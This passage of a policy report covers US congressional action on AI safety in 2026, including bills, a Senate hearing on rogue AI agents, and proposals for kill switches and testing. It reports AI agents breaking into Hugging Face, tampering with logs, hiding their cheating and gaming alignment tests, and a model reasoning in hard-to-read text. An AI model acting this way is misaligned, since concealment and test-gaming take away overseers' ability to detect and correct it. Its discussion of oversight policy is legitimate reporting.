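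Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House had time to act, since it can pass a bill in an afternoon when its leaders want to, but Johnson was unwilling. He said on September 15 that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Several Senate Republicans told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

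### Senators look for a deal

The Senate seemed closer to acting. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. John Thune, the majority leader, was writing the bill with Amy Klobuchar, and Ted Cruz was also working on it. Thune and Klobuchar had got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress.

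*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a Reuters report, described a draft by Senate negotiators. Under the draft, AI companies would have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming the public, and the government could block unsafe models. In return, the federal law would override state AI laws. Republicans who had spent a year warning against European-style rules would be accepting a federal power to block a product, which suggests how much they wanted to override the state laws.

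Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, and demanded independent testing. Cruz hoped his committee could soon amend and vote on a bill, but said the question was whether the parties would agree. Thune wondered whether his bill would gain any support. John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect a solution to reach a vote. The text had still not been released on September 15, and in December the newsletter Transformer did not count it among the three serious bills on advanced AI.

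Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on their 2025 bill for mandatory federal testing. In a letter that Solender (2026) obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they argued that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. The bill did not get a vote before the recess.

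Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask on September 16 for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. His bill would require AI companies to build a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that anything broader "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably until the new Congress.

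In the House, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had introduced a stronger version on July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's office explains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

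Kennedy's kill switch is useful when a company notices a problem and wants to stop. Lieu and Moran's is also useful when the company notices but carries on. Neither helps until somebody notices, and OpenAI's agents had worked to hide what they were doing. The extinction warnings concern systems that are even harder to stop, because they have copied themselves elsewhere or because people depend on them too much to turn them off. A kill switch is cheap and worth having, but it might well not work in the scenario that frightened Coxon's colleagues.

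Sanders also invited senators from both parties to a private one-hour briefing on September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. No AI company was on the program, so the senators would not hear a sales pitch, but they would also not hear from anyone who thought the danger was exaggerated. By contrast, Chuck Schumer's doomsday forum in 2023 had included a partner from Andreessen Horowitz.

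### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On September 30, the day after the companies signed Trump's safety accord, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. OpenAI answered that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Those meetings were private, whereas the hearing's five witnesses answered in public and under oath.

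Chris Painter, the president of METR, said OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some of them spent days concealing how they had cheated and tried to interfere with the logs. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and wanted companies to preserve its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Investigators often rely on that text to learn why a model did something. Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He told the senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in something that was not entirely English,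 and that they had no reliable way to deal with it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Daniel Kokotajlo's argument about automated research was the bleakest testimony of the day. He also criticized the inquiry into the attack. There had been several rogue swarms, including one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but METR could investigate only one. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. He wanted the companies to be far more transparent and to use less computing power for AI research.

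He also said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently gone through alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. This matters for almost every bill in Congress. If models increasingly behave well because they recognize the tests, as he fears, a law that requires a model to pass one before release could allow the release of the models people should worry about most.

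Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, described a different kind of danger, a hacker's use of AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the hacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. He asked Congress for two measures that would be sensible regardless of the extinction warnings: modernized rules for sharing information about cyberattacks and a clearer federal contact for utilities during an attack.

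The day before, Hawley had announced his own proposal, a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal hacking penalties can apply to both. He said that an AI agent is a product, and that a company should be responsible if its product crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to go further and adopt *strict liability* when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Under a recklessness standard, a victim has to show that the company ignored a serious risk. OpenAI could reply that it had tried to isolate its agents and that an unintended flaw had set them off. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to prove that the agents caused the harm. Ohm also warned that criminal hacking laws often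 require proof of intent, which suits cases against human hackers better than cases against a company whose software broke in without instructions.

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

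Liability is well suited to the Hugging Face attack, because there was a victim who could sue and a company that could pay. It would also give companies a reason to prevent small accidents, some of which might otherwise grow into large ones. But Hawley has returned to a remedy he preferred in 2023, and it still wouldn't work for human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

The senators then argued about China, though not entirely along party lines. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", since China could gain an advantage if America slowed down alone. Gallego objected that the Chinese government, which severely restricts the internet, was unlikely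 to let rogue agents operate freely in its own economy.

Gallego and Ernst could both be right, because China could strictly control what AI does inside the country and still build stronger models as fast as it can. Gallego's objection weakens the common assumption that any rule puts America at a disadvantage, since Chinese developers have rules to follow too. But it doesn't show that Beijing would accept limits on research.

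Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, saw growing agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough. He wanted to be sure the companies' promises were not "just empty declarations". Most Republicans at the hearing still sounded closer to Trump's position than to their chairman's.

### A new majority and an old veto

After their victory on November 3, Democrats will choose the committee chairs in both chambers from January, and so decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Cantwell, who published her own plan in October, would normally replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles that cover catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

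Lieu had privately proposed a select committee to Democratic leaders in September, but Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not yet decided on it. Some members complained that it would take work from existing committees, although most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance. A select committee would let a few members learn the subject properly instead of asking dozens to pick it up between other duties. It could also delay legislation, because panels of this kind, such as the House committee on China, can usually investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. The committees that dislike the idea would still have to handle the bills.

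A majority is also not enough to make a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any AI law in 2027 therefore needs either Trump's consent or the votes of a great many Republicans. Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and favors light regulation, concluded in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto created an opening for it.

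### Three new bills and two older ideas

Two weeks after the election, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include mandatory safety plans, incident reports, fines, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. They released a draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The next day Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act.

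Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the third bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with four other co-sponsors. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. The rules would be stricter for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, gives the thresholds. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly independent audit.

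Scott Peters of California, who had asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, supported the July bill. He said in a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that time to get AI policy right was running out. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected mainly that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the system of private auditors would take years to set up, and that it left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. ARI said the override had no end date, while Roll Call reported that it would last three years.

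Trahan's revised version answers both objections by leaving stronger state laws in place and letting the government block dangerous models, as SAFE and MONITOR do. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would enforce it | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government testing inside companies; federal safety standards; possible limits on the pace of AI progress | Commerce Department, which could block a model | Stronger state laws stay | Discussion draft |
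| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal approval before releasing an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department, using independent testers | Stronger state laws stay | Introduced December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Evaluation by independent testers, without binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department, which could block a model | Stronger state laws stay | Revised bill without Obernolte |
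| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Ability to slow or shut down the most powerful systems | Secretary of homeland security | No override reported | Introduced July 23 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause on advanced AI; ban on superintelligence | None reported | None reported | Announced in September |

None of the five bills had become law by December 5, and any that remain unfinished will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3. Schiff introduced MONITOR one month before that date, so he was presumably setting out a position for 2027.

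Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three new bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally, because a company can use a model for research months before selling it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, could require a company to keep people involved in the work. CAISI could also limit how fast the company's models improve, or the resources used to develop them, including computing power. It could therefore, in principle, order the cut in computing power that Kokotajlo had asked for.

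This is also SAFE's best answer to his doubts about testing, because an inspector can count the chips a company uses for AI research without interpreting a model's reasoning.

SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028. Kokotajlo gives even odds that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. A regulator needs time to hire people who understand the largest models, but the rules might begin just as the automation they are meant to slow was finishing.

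### What changed members' minds

Sponsors have given quite different reasons for acting:

| Member | Proposal | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Trahan (Democrat) | Draft that became the FRONTIER Act | The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Vote on their 2025 testing bill | AI agents hacking into websites and systems |
| Schiff (Democrat) | New AI legislation, before MONITOR | Warnings from experts and executives; developers losing control of agents |
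| Jacobs (Democrat) | SAFE AI Act | Models breaking out of tests and hacking companies |
| Beyer (Democrat) | SAFE AI Act | Recent incidents and experts' warnings |
| Maloy (Republican) | SAFE AI Act | Companies should show they have done their homework |

Trahan's reason comes from Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI and shows that part of this effort began well before September. The July version of FRONTIER can't have been a response to the Hugging Face disclosure either, since a bill like that takes more than two days to negotiate.

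Incidents appear in the table more often than warnings, and neither Republican in it mentions extinction. But politicians choose reasons they can defend, and after Trump called the danger a hoax, a Republican had good cause to talk about hackers instead. The warnings probably affected some members more than their public statements suggest.

The timing suggests that the warnings, more than the break-in, prompted the broad demand for action. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, and the demand came seven weeks later, within three days of Coxon's post. The August recess explains some of the earlier quiet, though members could still have posted on X. But warnings alone had not been enough before. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years. In September 2026 he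 could add that developers had already lost control of some agents, which he called "science fiction come to life".

The content of the proposals is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing or stated reasons. A break-in alone would be a reason for better containment, faster reporting and compensation for victims, and Hawley's liability bill offers the last of these. It would not obviously be a reason to limit how quickly AI may improve itself. That idea came from the people issuing warnings, including the lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and Dario Amodei in his September essay. Rep. Whitesides's office says that another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the employees' statement. That bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors by themselves. The Sanders–Casar proposal resembles the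 Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

The election probably did more to decide how strict the bills were. While Republicans controlled both chambers, a Democrat who wanted a law had to consider overriding the states, as Trahan did in July. Now Democrats can set the terms, and none of the three main bills overrides the states. Sponsors also think the subject can win votes, which is a reason to act even for those who don't believe that AI might kill everyone. In Transformer in December, Trahan argued that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters wanted, and Moran argued that Republicans needed to answer voters' worries about AI if they hoped to win.
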